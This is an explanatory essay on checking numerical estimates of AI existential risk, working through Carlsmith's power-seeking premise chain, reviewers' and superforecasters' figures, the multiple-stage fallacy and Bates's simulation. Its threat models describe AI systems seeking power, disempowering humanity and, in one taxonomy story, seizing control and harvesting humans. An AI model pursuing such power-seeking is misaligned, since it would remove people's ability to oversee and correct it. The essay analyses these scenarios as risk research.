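# Methods for Checking Quantitative Arguments about Existential Risk from Advanced AI

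## What a quantitative argument about AI catastrophe contains

A quantitative argument about AI catastrophe produces a number, usually the probability that advanced AI will kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future away from humanity, by some date. Most such arguments concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For years, researchers shared these numbers mostly among themselves. That changed in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, backed a resigning colleague's warning and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic. Others were more annoyed than frightened, including Gold (2026), who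 objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the figure was based on neither data nor a model.

A quantitative argument about AI catastrophe has four parts: an outcome with a deadline, a structure that connects the reasons to the final number, a set of inputs, and the arithmetic. Nobody can check the final number against a record of how often superintelligent AI has killed everyone, but a reader can check each part, including where the inputs came from. Any one part can be wrong even if the other three are sound.

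### The four parts in a small example

Suppose a writer (an invented one) announces a 6% chance of "AI doom by 2040" and shows the working:

- There is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040.
- If someone does, there is a 40% chance that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
- If both of those hold, there is a 30% chance that it takes control from humans for good.

Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

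**Outcome and deadline.** The calculation estimates the chance of a permanent loss of control, but many readers will take "doom" to mean that everyone dies. If only one takeover in four would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 1.5%. The date is also wrong, because only the first premise has a 2040 deadline. A system built in 2039 might take control in 2045, so 6% is the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2040 and a takeover follows at some point, not the chance of a takeover by 2040.

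People introduce faults of this kind when they repeat real estimates. Hubinger wrote ">10%" with no condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quoted the post in full, but the headline turns the lower bound into a flat 10%, and the opening paragraph adds the condition "without proper safeguards". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5% to AI causing extinction or similarly severe outcomes, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Nolan called the second figure close to Hubinger's. The numbers are close, but the survey counted outcomes other than extinction, and Nolan mentions no ten-year limit on the survey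 figure.

The 40% in the second premise has to be the chance of unintended goals if superintelligence arrives by 2040. Suppose the writer thinks that a system built early and in a hurry has a 60% chance of having unintended goals, that a later one has a 20% chance, and that early and late arrival are equally likely. The writer has used the average of the two cases, 40%, but the premise covers only the early one. The correct figure is 60%, which changes the answer to 9%.

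A chain can also leave out whole routes to the outcome. This one includes an AI taking control, but not people using AI to build a weapon. If the second route has a 3% chance of ending just as badly, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one of them is 1 − (0.94 × 0.97), or about 8.8%. The writer's 6% may be a fair estimate for the first route but too low for "AI doom" as a whole.

**Inputs.** The structure of the argument does not determine the 30% for a successful takeover. Using 10% instead gives an answer of 2%, and using 60% gives 12%, so two people can accept every step of the reasoning and still reach answers that differ by a factor of six. An input might come from a survey, from historical cases that someone judges comparable, or from the writer's own judgment, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

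**Arithmetic.** Suppose the writer lowers the last input from 30% to 20% in a second draft but forgets to update the headline figure. The product is now 4%, but the headline is still 6%. Anyone with a calculator can find this kind of mistake, and it is the kind people are most likely to end up agreeing about. Correct arithmetic gives only limited support to the headline figure, because the three inputs are still guesses.

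### What the percentage means

The 6% above is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, whether or not data or a model support it. A person with a 10% credence in an event thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. An insurer bases a figure such as a 2% yearly chance of flooding for a certain type of house on a count of houses, but the 6% is not based on any such count.

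This explains part of the September quarrel. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while in ordinary life almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Both groups read the number correctly, but they make different assumptions about the evidence for it. An aircraft engineer who gave a one-in-ten chance of disaster would presumably have test results to show. A percentage alone does not show whether the person giving it has studied a system and expects it to fail one time in ten, or has very little idea and does not want to say zero.

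Credences must obey the rules of probability, so a reviewer can check them for consistency even when there is no record to compare them with. A person's credences in an event and in its opposite must add up to 100%, and a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that contains it. The 2022 survey seems to break the second rule, because its median for extinction through losing control of AI was higher than its median for AI causing extinction in any way. One person who gave those two answers would be inconsistent, but group medians can show this pattern even if no respondent is, for instance if different people answered the two questions.

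The other basic tool is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. In symbols, P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, and the rule that links the two is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

For three premises the rule extends to P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), which is the multiplication in the invented example. An estimate made by multiplying the conditional probabilities of successive premises is called a premise chain. Under this rule, one person can honestly give two different numbers. The invented writer puts the overall chance at 6%, and the chance given that superintelligence arrives by 2040 at 12% (0.4 × 0.3). If the two numbers are quoted without the condition, they look like a contradiction or a change of mind.

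Some conditions are easy to miss because they concern what people will do. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, called "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. Nielsen had grown tired of hearing staff at AI companies use the phrase as though their own choices had no effect on the outcome. In the example, the 50% probability of building superintelligence by 2040 presumably rests on an assumption about what governments will do. If a treaty cut that probability to 25%, the answer would fall to 3%. I think Nielsen's argument doesn't require rejecting the concept altogether.

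A forecaster can estimate the chance of catastrophe under one fixed policy, or average it over the policies that governments might adopt. Either is legitimate, as long as the forecaster says which they did.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and risk

These numbers are informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warned that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

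"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term than "extinction." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. These include extinction, but also a world in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity or a totalitarian regime becomes impossible to remove. The paper reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery.

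The probability of AI taking control can be much higher than the probability of human extinction. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) used reference classes, sets of past cases that might resemble the arrival of human-level AI, to estimate the danger. The estimates for AI control over the resources humans now hold ranged from 5% to 60%, with a mean of about 16% to 26%. The estimates for extinction were far lower, and Freitas Groff placed existential risk somewhere between the two. The exercise was rough, as Freitas Groff acknowledges, but it shows how someone with a single view of the future could report a high or a low p(doom) depending on the definition.

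Public lists of such numbers mostly ignore differences in the outcome being estimated. Axios put computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction next to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different outcome. In Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, Nathan Lambert complained that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, and gave Hubinger credit for at least writing "kill all humans". A single p(doom) would hide Lambert's view that complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are well worth debating.

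A probability is also different from a risk, which depends on the size of the loss as well, although people use the words interchangeably. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tells readers that "the probability of x-risk" will mean the probability of extinction by AI. Gowers then uses the size of the loss to calculate that if mathematicians could cut that probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or one thousandth of the people now alive. When the possible loss is this large, a change in probability too small for anyone to detect in a forecast can matter a great deal.

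Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk into three factors:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, E is the exposure (the value of whatever the hazard puts at risk), and V is the vulnerability of the exposed thing to that hazard. The formula multiplies a probability by a value, so it gives an expected loss, although Benthall introduces risk as "the probability of loss". The invented chain fits the formula quite well. Its first two premises give a 20% probability of the hazard (a superintelligence with unintended goals), and its third gives a 30% vulnerability. It has no exposure term, so its 6% result is a probability and not yet a risk in the formula's sense.

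Benthall uses the formula to ask where the evidence would have to come from. In one common story, AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone. The virus is the direct hazard, and AI matters because it makes the virus cheaper or more likely. The same is true of a story in which rogue AI agents set off nuclear weapons. Both arguments depend on facts about viruses or nuclear war that AI researchers, as far as Benthall knows, have not established. If the fear is that AI will dominate humanity, the exposure is different, and evidence about vulnerability would have to come from people who study past attempts at domination, or the supply chains for energy and components that AI agents would need and humans could sabotage.

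This is a useful guide to whom to ask. Benthall also suggests that if such a virus is feasible, somebody may eventually build it without AI, so that AI only brings the date forward. Bringing the date forward changes an estimate with a ten-year deadline. The formula is easiest to apply when hazard and vulnerability are separate, as with a flood, which does not search for the weakest part of a wall. An intelligent adversary might do so, and then nobody can estimate vulnerability (V) without first specifying how capable the adversary is.

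### Bare credences, premise chains and computed models

People use the word "estimate" for things that offer a reviewer very different amounts to work with.

Hubinger's figure is a bare credence with no published derivation. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how AI might wipe humans out, so a reviewer has no structure to examine and no inputs to replace. According to Axios, Hinton, who has offered numbers of his own, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". A reviewer cannot re-derive such a number, but can still establish which outcome and deadline it refers to, check whether it fits the person's other statements, compare it with other people's answers, and look at how the person's earlier forecasts turned out.

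Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* uses a premise chain, multiplying the probabilities of six premises to reach a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" of about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A critic can redo the multiplication, change the inputs, dispute one premise while keeping the rest, or look for routes to catastrophe that the chain omits. Unlike a single percentage, the chain shows where two people disagree, even if its inputs are themselves bare credences.

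A computed model uses a spreadsheet or program to calculate the answer. *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a contest for essays on AI's future, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI and made its model public. Others can rerun a model like this and look for errors in its formulas. They can also do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how much the answer changes. Bates's model resembles a premise chain because it also works with conditional probabilities, but it uses ranges of values where a chain uses single numbers. A model that is easier to check is not necessarily more accurate, because a program can correctly compute the consequences of a bad assumption.

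There are six kinds of check. Checking a derivation means working out whether the stated premises give the stated number. Theoretical checks examine whether the arguments for those premises hold, for example the arguments that a highly capable system would tend to seek power. Rerunning a model shows whether its published code produces its published result, and how much that result depends on particular choices. Experiments and surveys study the people who supply the numbers, and test whether they would have given different numbers if the wording or answer scale had been different. Comparison with events means scoring forecasts whose outcomes are known. Forecasts of extinction can only be checked this way indirectly, through nearer events. Judging the source means asking what the person knows, how well they have forecast before, and what they stand to gain. This matters most when someone gives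 a probability without showing how they reached it, because readers have little else to go on. It matters much less once the author has published the reasoning.

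## Re-deriving estimates built from a chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith's premise chain is a good first case because he published all six numbers and some reasoning for each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one kind of disaster, in which people build AI systems that seek power over humans and permanently lose control of those systems. The systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly well what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

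Each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true, and the 2070 deadline covers the whole list:

1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
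4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Disempowerment (40%): this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514, which matches Carlsmith's "~5%". The product after each step is 65%, 52%, 21%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. These intermediate products are also forecasts. Anyone who accepts the inputs also accepts at least a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and that damage would be much easier to observe than the permanent end of human control.

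An appendix to the report compresses the argument into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. Carlsmith again gives the result as about 5%, but the exact product is 4.55%. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the shorter three, so the three-premise figure should be at least as high as the six-premise figure of 5.14%. The inconsistency is about half a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty Carlsmith admits to, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about AI.

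### Which premise matters most

The estimate multiplies six probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total, and in proportional terms all six premises matter equally. They differ in how far they can rise. If the catastrophe premise were certain, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Certainty about incentives would raise it to 6.4%, and certainty about either timelines or high-impact failures would raise it to 7.9%. Certainty about either alignment difficulty or disempowerment, the two premises at 40%, would raise it to 12.8%.

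In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving reasons or new values for the premises. Re-deriving the estimate narrows down what could have changed. If Carlsmith changed only one premise, it must have been alignment difficulty or disempowerment, because none of the other four could lift the total above 8% even at 100%. That premise would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. Raising both to 57% would also have been enough.

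The disempowerment premise is the most likely source of the increase, though Carlsmith may well have changed several numbers at once. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so few systems would do that much damage without killing everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic in his replies, and said he had been thinking about revising the premise to reflect a stronger link between the two.

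Carlsmith never treated the 5% as stable. The central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood and which considerations were salient. Low-end and high-end values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, though drawing the values at random from ranges narrowed that spread a little. A move from 5% to just over 10% is small by comparison.

### What other people did with the same premises

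Twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's argument. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The median is just under 3%, close to Carlsmith's own figure, but it's hard to call that agreement when the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, how likely the premises were. They first answered alone, then challenged each other, and made their final updates in May 2023. The table compares their final medians with the estimates of Carlsmith and three reviewers: Thorstad, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel.

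| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
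| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for most of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Thorstad's value is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment. The same two premises contribute most to Kokotajlo's higher number. Thorstad was sceptical that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and wanted a more positive argument for the claim.

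The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, giving them twice the combined probability, but they gave the last three a combined probability about fifty times lower. They expected the technology to arrive and to be hard to align, but expected people to contain the damage. They also doubted that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith did not revise the estimates much in response, partly because the superforecasters' written arguments were not persuasive and partly because their record on such long-range questions is less proven. Carlsmith also regards the final premise as largely an ethical question, which a good forecasting record does little to qualify someone to judge.

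Two of the reviewers gave an estimate of 2% for nearly opposite reasons, a difference that a survey collecting only p(doom) would have missed. David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Wallace's other numbers multiply to 17%, compared with 8% for Carlsmith's other five, so Wallace was more worried than Carlsmith about what would happen if the technology arrived. An anonymous reviewer gave 90% for timelines and 80% for alignment difficulty, but only 10% for high-impact failures. If APS systems appeared in 2035, Wallace's estimate should rise several-fold, while the anonymous reviewer's should barely change.

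### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to premise chains is that they make almost anything look improbable. The main example in Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

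Yudkowsky blamed three habits for errors in multi-stage estimates. First, people multiply the unconditional probability of each stage instead of its probability given that every earlier stage has happened. Even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how far a run of surprises would change their minds. Second, they forget other possible routes to the outcome. Third, they tend to give each stage a middling probability, so the product approaches zero as the list of stages grows.

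An invented example shows how large an error the first habit can cause. Suppose that the world is either careless about AI or careful, with equal probability, and that a disaster requires six stages to go wrong. Each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Averaged over the two worlds, each stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The true answer is about 27%, because there is a 50% chance that the world is careless, and in a careless world the chance that all six stages go wrong is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. The multiplication gives too low an answer because it keeps using 50% for later stages. Once the first stage has gone wrong, the world is probably careless, and the chance for the second stage rises to 82%.

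Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflected the method used to reach it. He argued that if an author tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

The estimates people gave allow a rough test of whether the number of steps drives the answer. If it drove Carlsmith's, the three-premise version should have come out about eight times higher than the six-premise one, but it came out slightly lower. This isn't strong evidence, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep the versions consistent. Soares, who had predicted a drop, did the same exercise on the spot and got 77% from three stages and 69% from six. Kokotajlo, who also worried about the fallacy, gave an overall estimate of 65%, but the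 six separate answers multiply to 44%.

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians, the largest apparent effect of all. However, the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' own products. Suppose three people judge two premises and answer 10% and 60%, 60% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. The three people's own products are 6%, 6% and 1%, with a median of 6%. Nobody in the example has made a mistake, so the superforecasters' gap could come from the fallacy, from taking medians, or from both.

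The effect may well be real, but where one person gave both kinds of answer, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 or less. It can't explain most of the disagreement between 5% and 77%, since Soares still gets 69% from six stages. An average credence of about 61% per premise produces Carlsmith's 5%, whereas Soares's 77% would require about 96%. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the premises, especially how hard alignment is and whether governments would react to a first disaster.

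Silver's forecast is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong, and events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is more careful, calling the fallacy "purported". It allows that Silver may have been justified in giving a low probability in advance. His more likely error was to think that if Trump passed four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each of the next two.

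### Why people decompose anyway

The formula behind a premise chain is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are right, their product is right, however many there are. Someone who thinks the result is too low should be able to identify which probability is too low. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post made this objection. One asked whether the fallacy was breaking a problem into stages at all, or making particular mistakes while doing so. Another quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, who remembered the top forecasters using this kind of decomposition all the time. Although this is a recollection rather than a measurement, it is some evidence against rejecting the method altogether.

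Carlsmith adds that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong together. The example in the exchange with Soares is a prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. A single gut-feeling probability for that would probably be too high. Carlsmith advises working out how many separate conditions an argument really has and, if a common cause ties several of them together, making that cause a premise. In the invented case above, the first premise should have been that the world is careless.

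Soares proposed a different remedy, writing a second chain for the opposite conclusion. Suppose that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment turns out to be fairly easy (75%), and researchers take the problem seriously and competently (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but they show that an author who looks cautious can reach a high or a low risk by choosing which outcome has to satisfy all the conditions.

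Carlsmith published "positive" versions of the argument, but they don't answer this objection, because they simply subtract each of the original credences from 100%. Survival then requires only one of the six premises to fail, so its probability is 95% by construction. Soares's survival chain also omits alternative routes, in this case routes to survival. If alignment is very easy, humanity might not need 20 years, so the three conditions are not all necessary. Writing both chains is still useful, because someone who gets 5% from one and 77.5% from the other has found a contradiction in their own beliefs and can look for the input that causes it.

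Critics also use the charge against individual stages, where it is more useful. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* brings it against a blogger who split the case for AI doom into five stages and reached a very optimistic conclusion. One commenter defended the blogger's estimate for a single stage, a roughly 70% chance that training on human feedback would leave most powerful AI systems posing no existential threat. The commenter argued that 70% is reasonable if the best current training methods work. The two sides are then arguing about whether a training method works, which evidence can help answer.

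### A ten-step chain about the arrival of AI

The same method can also produce a very low probability that the technology will arrive at all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The paper uses ten steps, each conditional on the ones before:

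- Someone invents the algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than humans do (40%).
- Running an AI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker (16%), companies mass-produce cheap, good robots (60%), and production of chips and power grows massively (46%).
- Nothing derails progress: not regulation (70%), delays caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) or a severe depression (95%).

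The product is 0.40%, matching the paper's figure. The cost step matters most, and making it certain would raise the product to 2.5%. The five derailments matter less than their number suggests, because removing all of them would raise it to only 1.1%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and tried to avoid it. They accepted that multiplying ten factors almost always gives a small product, and they adjusted each estimate for the conditions it assumed. For instance, they expected companies to build chip factories much faster if the algorithms had already been invented. Critics replied that they had still treated things that trade off against one another as separate requirements. A very efficient algorithm can make up for expensive chips, and a war might delay AI by three years without pushing it past 2043.

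If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, the chance that all five are is 1 in 32. But if only their total matters, and each varies symmetrically around its average, the chance that the total is above average is one half. The authors answered that they had averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs, and had counted only wars and other shocks severe enough to cause delay beyond 2043. That answers part of the objection, but it makes each step harder for others to estimate, because the 70% for war is no longer simply the chance of avoiding a war.

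The deadline is still 17 years off, so only a few of the steps can be judged. AI software has improved so much since 2023 that 60% for the algorithms step now looks low. The faster-learning step is harder to score because it covers nearly every human task, including physical ones, and people still disagree about what would count. The cost step can't be settled until an AI can replace a whole worker. The robot and chip steps depend on how much production would be enough. A war or a depression could still refute one of the last five steps, but nothing can confirm them before 2043.

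A reviewer can still work out what the chain implies if its early steps succeed. Assuming that both software steps succeed raises the total from 0.4% to 1.7%, and assuming that the cost step succeeds too raises it to 10.4%. A reader who would expect much more than 10% after seeing all three succeed should think that the later numbers are too low, as Yudkowsky thought Silver's were. However, the authors assumed that success would probably come late in the period. Success in 2030 would leave 13 years for building robots and chip factories, so the later numbers could rise without the original ones having been wrong.

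The low figure also depends heavily on the definition and the date. Sanders later wrote that AGI by 2043 is much more likely than the cheap, universal kind the title refers to, and that the paper gave 41% for 2100. Quoting the paper as showing less than a 1% chance of AGI would leave out both limits on its claim.

### Do the premises cover every route?

Carlsmith's six premises do not cover every route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound. Someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy one that did not look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. This addition covers only power-seeking AI, not people who deliberately use AI to do terrible things. The reviewer Eli Lifland estimated 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for existential catastrophe through AI by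 any route.

To look for missing routes systematically, a reviewer needs a list that is complete by construction. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, offer one for events that kill all or almost all humans. They first ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If so, they ask who had it, and the possible answers are states, other institutions, individuals, or AI systems themselves. Each category comes with a story:

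- With no intent to kill, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, farmland goes over to solar panels, and most people starve.
- States hand their defences to drones with automatic rules for retaliation, and a border incident grows into a world war.
- A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, and its plan to bargain with the vaccine fails.
- Terrorists rehearse the killing of everyone in simulated worlds until the plan works.
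- An AI system built to entertain people on social media obtains a more general AI, the two seize power, and once they no longer need human workers they use living things, humans included, as raw material.

Carlsmith's chain mainly covers the last of these. It might also partly cover the robot economy, depending on whether the machines gained their position by seeking power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith explicitly excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, so the 5% leaves out most versions of the stories about states, companies and terrorists. Quoting that figure as the total risk from AI implicitly treats the risk from those routes as zero.

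A scenario can fit several categories, as when a company starts a war and a state finishes it. Critch and Tsimerman assign each scenario to the first category it matches, in the order above, so the probabilities of the five categories can be added. If a forecaster gave 5% to the AI category and 1% to each of the other four (invented numbers), the total would be 9%. The rule also affects what each number means. Intent to kill only some people counts as intent if nearly everyone dies as a result. The story about the two AI systems includes a world war in which humans on both sides kill one another, so a strict reader might move it to an earlier category. Two forecasters would have to agree on such cases before comparing their figures for "intentional omnicide by AI".

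The list is complete only for killing. By design, it excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, so a forecaster who wants the probability of extinction needs a sixth category. A forecaster who wants the probability of existential catastrophe must also add futures in which people survive without any power, which are central to Carlsmith's argument. Neither account contains the other, because the taxonomy omits bloodless takeovers and Carlsmith's chain omits wars and terrorism.

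This kind of completeness is easy to achieve, because every killing is either intended or not. Each scenario has a place on the list, even if no one has thought of it. The paper attaches no probabilities to its categories, and a forecaster still has to decide how much probability to allow within each category for events that no one has described.

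## How uncertainty in the inputs and in the model changes the answer

Carlsmith's chain uses a single number for each of its six premises, although Carlsmith was unsure of them all. A reviewer can replace each number with a range of values and see how the answer changes. This addresses parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the right values for a model's inputs. It does not reduce model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right structure.

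### Averaging a product of uncertain numbers

Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, and a forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the values are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, with products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The ordinary mean of these products is 25%, which the forecaster could also get by using 50% for each premise. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of the four products multiplied together, is 9%.

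The two values might instead always move together, perhaps because both depend on how hard AI is to control. Then the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises to 41%.

| How the two values are related | Possible products | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 9% |
| Always the same | 1%, 81% | 41% | 9% |
| Always opposite | 9% | 9% | 9% |

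The means differ because of a general rule:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E is the mean, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Each value here is 40 percentage points from its mean of 50%, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 when they move together, zero when they are independent, and −0.16 when they move in opposite directions. The geometric mean is the same in all three cases because it depends on the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and correlation doesn't change the average of a sum.

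The forecaster's credence in the catastrophe should be the ordinary mean, because over many situations like the second one, half with a 1% risk and half with an 81% risk, catastrophe would follow about 41% of the time. A chain of single numbers can reach the same answer if its second number is conditional on the first premise. That conditional chance is 82%, as in the example of the careless and careful worlds, and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The distribution also shows how far the estimate might move if the forecaster learned more.

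### Bates's simulation

Bates, whose background is in health economics, was answering a question set by the Future Fund, the philanthropic organization that ran the essay contest. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone invents AGI, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction.

Bates took the inputs from a survey of 42 readers of three online communities with a strong interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but they assumed that AGI had been invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated out cases where people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. The average answers ranged from 57% for AI permanently disempowering humanity to 97% for strong incentives to build it, and the product of all six averages was 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall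 risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 5,000 runs. For each run, the simulation picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions and multiplied their answers. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. To get the headline figure of 1.6%, Bates converted each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted it back into a probability.

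Low results are common because one low answer is enough to produce them. If one of the six answers drawn in a run is 10%, the result cannot exceed 10%, however high the other five are.

Several checks supported this account of the mechanism:

- Using only the self-described experts, 35% to 40% of results were below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis.
- Using the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, with the odds raised to match the fund's overall figure, the share was about the same as for the experts. Bates called this adjustment ad hoc.
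- Moving each of Carlsmith's own inputs by at most 1% gave almost exactly the ordinary product, so the code was not producing low results by itself.
- Merging the six premises into four barely changed the headline figure.

A reader of the essay suggested leaving out extreme answers, which proved a more damaging check. Removing the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, roughly four answers per question, raised the headline estimate by a factor of four, to about 7%.

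### Is the geometric mean the right summary?

Many readers objected that nobody should act on the 1.6%, and the simulation's results support the objection. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 results was about 9.6%.

One reader illustrated the difference with a gamble that has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, with even odds between the two. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The mean chance of winning is 25%, which gives an average gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds implies a 9% chance, which would give an average loss of about $11. Anyone who relied on the 9% figure to turn down a long series of such gambles would forgo an average of $5 on each.

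A reviewer can also use Bates's figures to trace the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The 18.7% is a product of six averages, each a geometric mean of odds, which gives a lot of weight to answers such as 99.9%. When Bates used ordinary means for the six questions, the product was 9.7%, almost the same as the mean of the simulation. Letting the inputs vary independently therefore did not change the mean, as the covariance rule predicts. The fall came from changing the type of average twice, once for the inputs and once for the results.

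Bates replied that there were good arguments for pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, partly because an ordinary mean treats 99% and 99.99% as nearly the same. But he held this preference weakly, and thought the distribution mattered more than any average of it. He gave the example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. The owner learns that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all others have a 1% risk. The sensible response is to find out who wired the house, which the owner would not know to do from the 10% figure alone.

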